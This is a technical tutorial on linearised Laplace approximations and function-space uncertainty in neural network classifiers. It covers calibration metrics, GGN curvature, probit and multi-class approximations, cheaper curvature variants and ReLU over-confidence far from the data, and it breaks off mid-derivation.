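# Linearised Laplace and function-space uncertainty in neural networks: high entropy away from the data and under-confidence on valid inputs

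## What a confident prediction is and how confidence is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence in its prediction. Ordinary training often makes this confidence too high, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Linearised Laplace, and a family of methods that put a prior on the network's input-output function, try to correct this by adding variance to the network's outputs. The variance should be large where training data are scarce, which makes the class probabilities there more equal. However, it can also lower confidence on ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly.

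### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. For $C$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the probability of the first class.

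Doubling all three logits in that example doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the confidence to 0.997. Over-confidence arises in roughly this way during training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that even after a network classifies almost every training example correctly, higher confidence still reduces the training loss. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number $T$, tuned on held-out data. When $T$ is above 1, this lowers confidence on every input, and as $T$ grows every probability approaches $1/C$.

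Confidence depends only on the top class. Predictive entropy uses the whole list:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln C$ when each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$. The maximum is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, so raw entropies from tasks with different numbers of classes are not comparable. Within one task, predictions with the same confidence can also have different entropies. A ten-class prediction with confidence 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 if the remaining probability is all on one other class, and 1.79 if it is spread evenly over the other nine.

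### One set of weights or many

Training normally ends with one set of weights $w$. The usual procedure minimises the negative log-probability of the training labels plus a penalty on large weights, and this has a Bayesian reading. A prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, where $\alpha$ is the prior precision (a small $\alpha$ means a wide prior):

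$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1} I)$$

The posterior is the distribution over the weights after the data $\mathcal{D}$ have come in. It is the prior, reweighted by how well each setting of the weights predicts the training labels:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Take logarithms and flip the sign:

$$-\ln p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = -\sum_{n} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

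The right-hand side is the ordinary regularised training loss. So the weights that minimise the loss are also the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and the network with those weights is the MAP network. (In practice an optimiser finds some good peak, with no guarantee that it is the highest.)

The MAP network makes its predictions as if every other setting of the weights were impossible. A fully Bayesian prediction averages over all of them in proportion to their posterior probability, which gives the posterior predictive:

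$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

The average tends to be less confident than the MAP prediction, as a two-class example shows. Suppose the MAP network has a logit of 3 at some input, which is a probability of 0.953, and two equally plausible settings of the weights give logits of 1 and 5. The average logit is still 3, but the average probability is 0.862. The sigmoid flattens out near 1, so the probability falls more when the logit drops to 1 than it rises when the logit increases to 5. The integral has no exact solution for a real network. Linearised Laplace replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, which makes an approximate answer feasible to compute.

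Each setting of a network's weights gives a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior on weights implies a prior on functions. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions defined without weights. *Gaussian Processes* (Rasmussen, 2023) defines it as one in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The process is fully determined by a mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A popular kernel is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values become nearly unrelated. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior has a closed form. With this kernel, a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and one observation with noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 at a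 distance of 1, and practically back to 1 at a distance of 3. This return to the prior away from the data makes Gaussian processes attractive as function-space priors for networks.

Deep ensembles are the standard alternative, and they need no explicit prior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, and then average the predicted probabilities. They also tried giving each network a random resample of the data, but performance got worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The average is close to each member's prediction when the members agree and flatter when they disagree. For example, two members that put 0.95 on opposite classes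 average to 0.5. According to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the usual explanation for the disagreement is that different starts end in separate low-loss regions of weight space, which a single Gaussian around one MAP estimate cannot cover. An ensemble of five needs five times the training, storage and test-time computation of a single network.

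### Noisy labels and missing data

An even spread of probabilities can have two causes. A blurred handwritten digit might be a 1 or a 7, and people labelling it will split between the two however many of them there are. This noise in the labels is called aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also be unsure about a digit because its script never appeared in the training set, which more data would resolve. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and in the Bayesian approach it is the spread of the posterior over the weights.

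The entropy of the posterior predictive splits along the same line:

$$H[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree. For example, if both networks in an ensemble of two assign 0.5 to each of two classes, the total entropy is 0.693, all of it in the first term. If one network instead assigns 0.99 to the first class and the other assigns 0.99 to the second, the averaged prediction and total entropy are the same, but 0.056 of the entropy is in the first term and 0.637 is in the second.

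Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can be labelled differently when the model class or input features change. For example, a sharper scan of the blurred digit would turn some of the "noise" into missing information. The distinction still matters for a method that adds variance to a trained network. The MAP network already has some entropy from noisy labels, so the relevant measure is how far the method raises entropy above that baseline, and on which inputs.

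### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. In symbols, with predicted label $\hat{y}$, true label $y$ and confidence $\hat{p}$:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is separate from accuracy. On a balanced ten-class problem, a model that outputs 0.1 for every class on every input is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only 10% of the time and its predictions are useless for telling the classes apart.

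The simplest check is the confidence gap, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

A negative gap means under-confidence and a positive gap means over-confidence. The more common number in the literature is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, Guo and colleagues sort the predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of equal width by confidence, usually 15 of them, and average the absolute differences between accuracy and mean confidence:

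$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model that makes 1,000 predictions with an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.80 has a gap of 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. If every prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.80, they all fall in one bin and the ECE is 0.10. If the confidences vary, the ECE is at least 0.10, and exactly 0.10 if no bin is over-confident. A second model that makes the same predictions with a confidence of 1.00 has a gap of +0.10, but its ECE is also 0.10. The ECE alone therefore can't distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence.

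The third measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true label. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. The table below compares the two earlier models with one whose confidence matches its accuracy. The NLL column assumes two classes, so a wrong prediction at 0.80 leaves 0.20 for the true label.

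| Confidence on every prediction | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.362 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.10 | infinite |

The over-confident model's NLL is infinite because it gave 100 true labels a probability of zero. The under-confident model's NLL is only 0.037 above the ideal. NLL also does not reliably show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, because a constant confidence of 0.96 would score 0.359, about the same as 0.80 does.

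Several groups have tried to make the ECE show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) removes the absolute value from the ECE. The bins then no longer matter, and the sum equals accuracy minus mean confidence, which is the confidence gap with its sign reversed. A positive signed ECE in that paper therefore means under-confidence. Opposite errors cancel in any signed average. If half the predictions are under-confident by 0.10 and the other half over-confident by 0.10, the gap is zero while the ECE is 0.10. This rarely mattered in the paper's experiments, because most models erred in one direction on nearly all their predictions. It matters more when a test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the gap then needs to be computed separately for each group.

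Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the calibration error exactly into an over-confident part and an under-confident part. For top-class confidence, the two parts sum to the calibration error and their difference is the confidence gap, so reporting both parts reveals errors that cancel in the gap. They also warn that the binned ECE tends to be too high. In a bin of 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 0.90, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.03, and taking the absolute value turns that noise into an apparent error of about 0.024 on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The confidence gap does not have this bias. Over 1,000 predictions at the same accuracy, its standard error is about 0.01, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a gap of −0.10.

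### Which way trained networks err

In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. A much older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%. The large network's mean confidence was well above its accuracy, and most work on adding uncertainty to networks takes that over-confidence as its starting point.

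Newer neural networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image models on ImageNet and found them under-confident on in-distribution inputs. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ECE does not show the direction of the error, but reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence bin by bin, showed that ConvNeXt was under-confident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

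Temperature scaling can make calibration worse on unfamiliar inputs. Hekler and colleagues found that corrupting the images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the newer models' under-confidence. For a model named EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. One temperature for all inputs cannot raise confidence on clean images and lower it on corrupted ones. A variance that depends on the input could in principle lower confidence only where needed, but if a network is already under-confident on clean images, any variance added there would make it more so.

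A method is right to lower confidence only where the network would err. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) quantifies this. In a two-class problem, lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 0.17 to the loss on each correct prediction and subtracts 1.39 from the loss on each wrong one. The change therefore reduces the average loss only on groups of inputs where the network errs more than about 11% of the time. On a group with a 2% error rate, it increases the average loss.

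Some out-of-distribution inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a picture of a house number given to an animal classifier. Accuracy means little for these inputs, so the usual test is whether the entropy rises towards $\ln C$. A method that raised entropy on every input would also pass this test, so the result is informative only alongside the confidence gap on valid inputs.

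## Fitting a linearised Laplace approximation to a trained network

Linearised Laplace is applied to a trained network and needs no further training. It estimates how far the weights could move from the MAP estimate without making the fit to the training data much worse, and how much the logits would change over that range. The method then uses both the logits and their variance to compute the class probabilities for each input.

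### A Gaussian over the weights

Write $L(w)$ for the regularised training loss, which equals the negative log posterior up to a constant. Close to the MAP estimate $w^*$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top \nabla^2 L(w^*)\,(w-w^*)$$

The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Flipping the sign and exponentiating turns the quadratic into a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $[\nabla^2 L(w^*)]^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where the loss is flat. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out that the Gaussian shape comes only from stopping the expansion at the quadratic term. The true posterior may have several peaks, and the approximation covers only the region around one of them.

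The exact MAP estimate of a large network is unavailable, so the trained weights are usually used instead. They fit the assumed prior only if training used the corresponding weight decay. Most training code minimises the average loss over $N$ examples plus $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Multiplying this objective by $N$ gives the matching prior precision, $\alpha = N\delta$, which is 25 for 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.0005$. Any other $\alpha$ still gives a valid Gaussian, but its centre is no longer the peak of the posterior for that prior.

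Next comes the curvature. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian at input $x$, with one row per logit and one column per weight. For a single training example, the chain rule splits the second derivative of the loss in two:

$$\nabla^2_w\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, w)\big] = J(x)^\top \Lambda\, J(x) - \sum_{c} r_c\, \nabla^2_w f_c(x,w)$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $r_c$ is the residual (the label, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability), and $\Lambda$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The last term needs second derivatives of the whole network, which are too expensive. It can also make the total curvature negative in some directions, and then the inverse is not a covariance at all. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, leaves that term out:

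$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n\, J(x_n)$$

This is the standard choice, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, assumes it throughout.

With two classes, $\Lambda$ is the number $p(1-p)$. It equals 0.25 when the network predicts $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when it predicts 0.999. So about 250 training points classified at 0.999 add as much curvature as one point at 0.5, if they all have the same Jacobian. With $C$ classes, $\Lambda$ is the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$.

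The Gaussian prior adds its precision to every direction, and inverting the sum gives the covariance of the weights:

$$S = (G + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

Because $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, $S$ is a proper covariance for any $\alpha$ above zero. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, note that this holds for any weights, which helps when training has stopped short of the minimum. Their open-source library, laplax, multiplies $G$ by vectors one Jacobian product at a time, so it never has to store $G$. Each multiplication by $G$ sums over the whole training set, and estimating the curvature takes many of them. The library then returns a function from $\alpha$ to the posterior, so users can try another prior precision without re-estimating the curvature.

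The eigenvectors of $G$ make $S$ easy to read. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the posterior variance is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

If the data constrain a direction strongly, $\lambda_i$ is large and the variance is close to $1/\lambda_i$. The variance stays at its prior value, $1/\alpha$, in directions the data do not constrain at all, where $\lambda_i$ is zero.

### A variance for each logit

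To carry the weight uncertainty over to the outputs, replace the network by its first-order expansion around $w^*$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,w^*) + J(x)(w-w^*)$$

This function is linear in the weights, but it can be as complicated a function of $x$ as the original network. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logits at $x$ have mean $f(x,w^*)$, the ordinary MAP logits, and covariance $J(x)\,S\,J(x)^\top$. For a single logit this is one number:

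$$v(x) = J(x)\,S\,J(x)^\top = \sum_i \frac{(J(x)u_i)^2}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvector of $G$. An input gets a large variance if its logit is sensitive to weight directions that the training data left free.

In the two-class case, with mean logit $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is approximately

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The derivation swaps the sigmoid for a similar curve, the Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian is known exactly:

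$$\int \Phi(\kappa z)\,\mathcal{N}(z; m, v)\,dz = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa m}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2 v}}\right)$$

Choosing $\kappa^2 = \pi/8$ makes the two curves equally steep at zero, and swapping the sigmoid back in gives the formula, which is called the probit approximation. It divides the logit by a number that is never below 1, so with two classes linearised Laplace can lower the confidence but never raise it or change the predicted class.

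Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0, the prior precision is 1, and an input has a logit of 3 and a Jacobian of length 2. The MAP probability is 0.953. The effect of the added variance depends on where the Jacobian points:

| Eigenvalue along the Jacobian | Weight variance | Logit variance $v$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.87 |

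For the last row, numerical integration gives 0.870 and the formula gives 0.867, so the approximation is good here. The prior precision has a much bigger effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability in the last row drops to 0.68, while the one in the first row stays at 0.95.

### The same model as a Gaussian process

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that the linearised network is also a Gaussian process. Before any data come in, the weights have variance $1/\alpha$ each and the outputs are linear in them, so the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is the inner product of the Jacobians:

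$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

Apart from the factor $1/\alpha$, this is the neural tangent kernel, a well-studied object in the theory of wide networks. Two inputs are strongly related under it if the same weight changes move both of their logits. For a single logit, the posterior variance is then

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\big[k(X,X)+\Lambda^{-1}\big]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs and $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $p_n(1-p_n)$. This is the prior variance at $x$ minus the part that the training data remove, and it equals $J(x)SJ(x)^\top$ exactly.

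The weight-space and function-space calculations give the same $v$ in an example with one training point. The point has $p = 0.5$ and the same Jacobian as the test input, the Jacobian has length 2, and $\alpha = 1$. In weight space, $G$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, so $v = 4/(1+1) = 2$. In function space, $k$ is 4 for every pair of these inputs and $\Lambda^{-1}$ is 4, so $v = 4 - 16/(4+4) = 2$.

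The two forms require different amounts of computation because $G$ has a row for every weight, while the kernel matrix has a row for every logit of every training example. With 1,000 training images and ten classes, the kernel matrix is 10,000 by 10,000 however large the network is. The kernel's prior variance is $\lVert J(x)\rVert^2/\alpha$, whereas a squared-exponential kernel has the same prior variance at every input. The uncertainty far from the data therefore depends on how the Jacobian grows there.

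### Probabilities for many classes

The average of a softmax over Gaussian logits has no closed form. The direct solution is to draw logit vectors from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the results. Faster formulas exist, and laplax includes several. The simplest is the extended probit, which shrinks each logit by its own variance before the softmax:

$$p_c \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{m_c}{\sqrt{1+\pi v_c/8}}\right)$$

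It ignores the covariances between logits, and this can distort the confidence in either direction. Consider two classes whose logits differ by 3 on average. In the case of opposed errors, the logits are 1.5 and −1.5, each with variance 1, and their covariance is −1, so the difference has variance 4. In the case of shared errors, the logits are 3 and 0, each with variance 4, and their covariance is also 4. They always move together, so the difference has no variance, and the difference is all that the softmax depends on. Two other formulas in laplax work with pairs of logits, and one of them includes the covariance:

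| Method | Opposed errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extended probit | 0.927 | 0.867 |
| Pairwise, without covariance | 0.904 | 0.814 |
| Pairwise, with covariance | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| Exact average | 0.870 | 0.953 |

Shared errors arise naturally because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Training labels therefore cannot constrain such a shift, and it keeps its full prior variance. If only the last layer is uncertain, the shift contributes $1/C$ of the prior variance to every logit, however much data there is. The extended probit then lowers confidence because of variance that does not affect the true average.

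Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the softmax itself. Their networks pass each logit through a sigmoid and divide by the sum over classes, which allows a closed form built from the probit approximation:

$$p_c \approx \frac{\sigma\big(m_c/\sqrt{1+\pi v_c/8}\big)}{\sum_j \sigma\big(m_j/\sqrt{1+\pi v_j/8}\big)}$$

The shortcut divides the average numerator by the average denominator instead of averaging the ratio. This is harmless if the denominator hardly varies. Applied to a softmax, the shortcut gives $p_c \propto \exp(m_c + v_c/2)$, which can be very inaccurate. With mean logits of 3 and 0 and a variance of 4 on the first only, it raises the confidence from 0.953 to 0.993, while the exact average is 0.870.

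On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues kept the Gaussian over the logits fixed and changed only this last step. With sigmoid outputs, the ECE was 0.0101 with the closed form and 0.0153 when averaging 1,000 samples. With $\Phi$ in place of the sigmoid, the figures were 0.0114 and 0.0118. Sampling is unbiased, so the closed form's lower ECE in the sigmoid case means that its approximation error happened to improve calibration. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that the integral is accurate. The method also requires further training of an existing softmax network. The ImageNet models started from a pretrained one and trained for another 50 epochs.

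Another option is the Laplace bridge, which converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Weber and colleagues write that it often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when variances are large, while Mucsányi and colleagues report that it does much worse than sampling. For a softmax network, samples drawn with the full covariance are the safest reference. Drawing 1,000 logit vectors adds only about 7% to the time of one forward pass of a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

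### Why not run the original network?

Linearising the network is an extra approximation, but without it the Laplace method underfits badly, and its predictions are often poor even on the training data. The version without linearisation, called sampled Laplace, draws weights from the same Gaussian, runs the original network with each draw and averages the predictions.

Immer and colleagues traced the problem to the GGN. Dropping the second-derivative term is justified if every residual is zero or if the network is linear in its weights. Zero residuals would require a perfect fit to every label, which is neither realistic nor desirable. The Gaussian obtained with the GGN is therefore the posterior of the linearised network, and predictions should use that network too. They illustrated this with a two-weight model, $f(x) = 5\tanh(wx+b)$, and 100,000 samples from its true posterior. The true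 posterior was skewed, but the Gaussian was symmetric and extended into a region where the true posterior had no mass. Weights from that region gave extremely wrong predictions in the original model but reasonable ones in the linearised model, whose average prediction came close to the true answer.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the bad samples to directions in weight space that leave the linearised outputs unchanged on all the training data, however far the weights move. A large network has many such directions. $G$ has eigenvalue zero along them, so the Gaussian gives them the full prior variance $1/\alpha$. In the original network, the outputs on the training data stay constant only along curved paths, so moving the weights in a straight line can change them.

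One of their examples is the network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and a single training input $x = 1$, the output is 1. Raising $w_1$ by $t$ and lowering $w_2$ by $t$ does not change the linearised output, but the real output becomes $(1+t)(1-t) = 1-t^2$ for $t$ up to 1. With a prior precision of 1, one standard deviation in this direction is $t = 0.71$, which reduces the real output to 0.5. The real output stays at 1 only if the product $w_1w_2$ stays at 1.

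If this account is right, sampled Laplace should underfit less when fewer directions are free. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, and the underfitting shrank. They also built a sampler, called Laplace diffusion, that follows the curved paths. It moves away from the MAP estimate in many small random steps, recomputes the GGN after each one and predicts with the original network. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step.

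The comparison below covers handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The confidence gap is the reported confidence minus the reported accuracy.

| Data | Method | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 0.589 | 0.146 | +0.443 | 3.812 |
| MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 0.968 | 0.926 | +0.042 | 0.306 |
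| MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 0.988 | 0.987 | +0.001 | 0.042 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 0.618 | 0.098 | +0.520 | 4.507 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 0.897 | 0.862 | +0.035 | 0.423 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 0.900 | 0.906 | −0.006 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled Laplace | 0.843 | 0.717 | +0.126 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised Laplace | 0.951 | 0.863 | +0.088 | 0.614 |
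| CIFAR-10 | Laplace diffusion | 0.952 | 0.905 | +0.047 | 0.345 |

Sampled Laplace had near-chance accuracy on the first two datasets, yet its mean confidence was still around 0.6. It looks better on CIFAR-10 because getting meaningful samples there required a large prior precision, which shrinks the variance to almost nothing and defeats the purpose of the method. Linearised Laplace was mildly over-confident on all three datasets, so the procedure does not automatically produce under-confidence. It was also six points less accurate than Laplace diffusion on MNIST, even though its average logits are those of the MAP network. With more than two classes, averaging probabilities over noisy logits can change the predicted class.

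Some of the reported numbers cannot be right. The paper gives an NLL of 0.001 for a Fashion-MNIST model that is wrong 9.4% of the time, but the true label gets at most half the probability on each mistake, so the NLL must be at least 0.065. The paper also gives linearised Laplace an ECE of 0.251 on MNIST, when its reported confidence and accuracy allow at most 0.106. The large differences in accuracy do not depend on these numbers.

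Weber and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, using a three-layer network to fit a noisy sine wave. With the full GGN and a prior precision chosen from a grid by marginal likelihood, the NLL was 0.85 for linearised predictions and 4.30 for sampled ones. When they treated only the last layer as uncertain and tuned the prior precision on NLL by gradient descent, the values were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.54. The network is already linear in its last-layer weights, so linearising it in those weights changes nothing, and the remaining difference presumably comes from using a finite number of samples.

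### Cheaper versions of the curvature

The full covariance is out of reach for most networks. For an image network with 1.73 million weights, $S$ has about 3 trillion entries, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size. Every practical version therefore simplifies $G$ or treats some weights as fixed. At a given prior precision, this changes the logit variance in the following ways:

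| Version | What it keeps | Effect on the logit variance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One curvature value per weight | Up or down, depending on the input |
| Kronecker-factored | Two small matrices per layer | Up or down, depending on the input |
| Low-rank | The largest eigenvalues of $G$ | Up |
| Last layer or other sub-network | The curvature among the chosen weights | Down |

The diagonal version can overestimate variance on familiar inputs and underestimate it on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model has two weights and the training data constrain only their sum, so that $G$ has eigenvalue 100 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$. Every entry of $G$ is then 50, and with $\alpha = 1$ the diagonal version gives each weight a variance of 1/51. For a Jacobian of length 2 along $(1,1)$, as on the training data, the logit variance rises from 0.04 to 0.08. For a Jacobian of the same length along $(1,-1)$,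 which the data do not constrain, it falls from 4 to 0.08, the same value as on familiar inputs. When more weights share one constraint, the variance on familiar inputs can rise by far more than a factor of two.

The Kronecker-factored version keeps the correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. It approximates a layer's block of $G$ by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature at its outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block would have 69 billion entries, while the two factors have about 524,000 in total. Their product can be inverted by inverting each factor separately. But a sum of Kronecker products over the training data is not generally a Kronecker product, so the error has no fixed sign even within a layer.

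A low-rank version computes only the top eigenvectors of $G$ and treats all other eigenvalues as zero. The variance along the neglected directions is then the prior variance, so the approximation can only add uncertainty. In the earlier three-direction example, keeping only the eigenvalue of 100 would lower the probability along the direction with eigenvalue 1 from 0.90 to 0.87.

Sub-network versions have the opposite bias. They fix most weights at the MAP estimate and fit the Gaussian to the rest. The popular special case is last-layer Laplace, and Gillis and Trappenberg observe that most practical Laplace methods are of this kind. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that every sub-network underestimates the average predictive variance of the full method, and that adding weights to the sub-network never makes the shortfall worse. The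 reason is visible from another way of writing the variance:

$$J\,(G+\alpha I)^{-1}J^\top = \max_{u}\ \frac{(Ju)^2}{u^\top (G+\alpha I)\,u}$$

The maximum is over all possible weight changes $u$. A sub-network restricts $u$ to changes that keep the fixed weights unchanged, so its maximum cannot be larger. A last-layer model may therefore look less under-confident than the full method simply because it leaves out variance. This comparison assumes equal prior precision, and a wider prior on the sub-network can restore some of the missing variance.

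Subnet Diagonal, an existing rule for choosing which weights to keep, picks those with the smallest curvature because their posterior variance is largest. But small curvature usually means that the weight hardly affects the output. For example, with 100 training examples, unit noise and $\alpha = 1$, a weight whose gradient is 1 has a posterior variance of 0.0099, while one whose gradient is 0.01 has a posterior variance of 0.99. Multiplying each variance by the squared gradient gives contributions to the output variance of 0.0099 and 0.000099, so the first weight contributes 100 times more despite its smaller posterior variance.

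Raha and colleagues therefore keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients, a method they call Gradient-Laplace. If all weights have the same prior variance and the correlations between gradients have a sufficiently simple structure, the selected subset becomes the best of its size as the training set grows, and the one chosen by Subnet Diagonal becomes the worst. Their second method, Greedy-Laplace, also accounts for correlations between weights. They tested both on a song-dating task with 98,801 weights and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1.73 million. At comparable sizes, both methods matched the full method's predictive standard deviation at least as well as the last layer did. Greedy-Laplace had its clearest advantage on the largest network.

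These guarantees apply to inputs from the same distribution as the training data, because the theory averages the variance over such inputs. A weight with almost no gradient on familiar images could have a large gradient on unfamiliar ones. Gradient-Laplace would tend to fix that weight at its trained value, removing the uncertainty it should have contributed on the unfamiliar images.

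## How confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input $x$, a ReLU classifier's confidence on $dx$ tends to 1 as the number $d$ grows, even though $dx$ ends up looking nothing like the training data.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes linearly with $d$, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 1, unless another logit has exactly the same slope as the top one.

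Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. If a two-class network has a logit of $2d$ at distance $d$, its confidence is 0.88 at $d=1$ and 0.99995 at $d=5$. With a temperature of 2, it reaches 0.99995 at $d=10$ instead. Some other classifiers do not become more confident far from the data. In a radial basis function network, for example, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, so all the logits go to zero far away and the confidence tends to $1/C$ for $C$ classes. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem needs an unbounded input space. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

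### What the added variance changes

Consider two classes and a single logit. Far out on the ray, the logit is about $m'd$, where $m'$ is its slope. The slope itself depends on the weights, so the Jacobian also grows in proportion to $d$. The logit variance $v = JSJ^\top$ contains the Jacobian twice and therefore grows like $v'd^2$ for some constant $v'$. Putting both into the probit approximation gives

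$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m'd}{\sqrt{1+\pi v'd^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\!\left(m'\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi v'}}\right)$$

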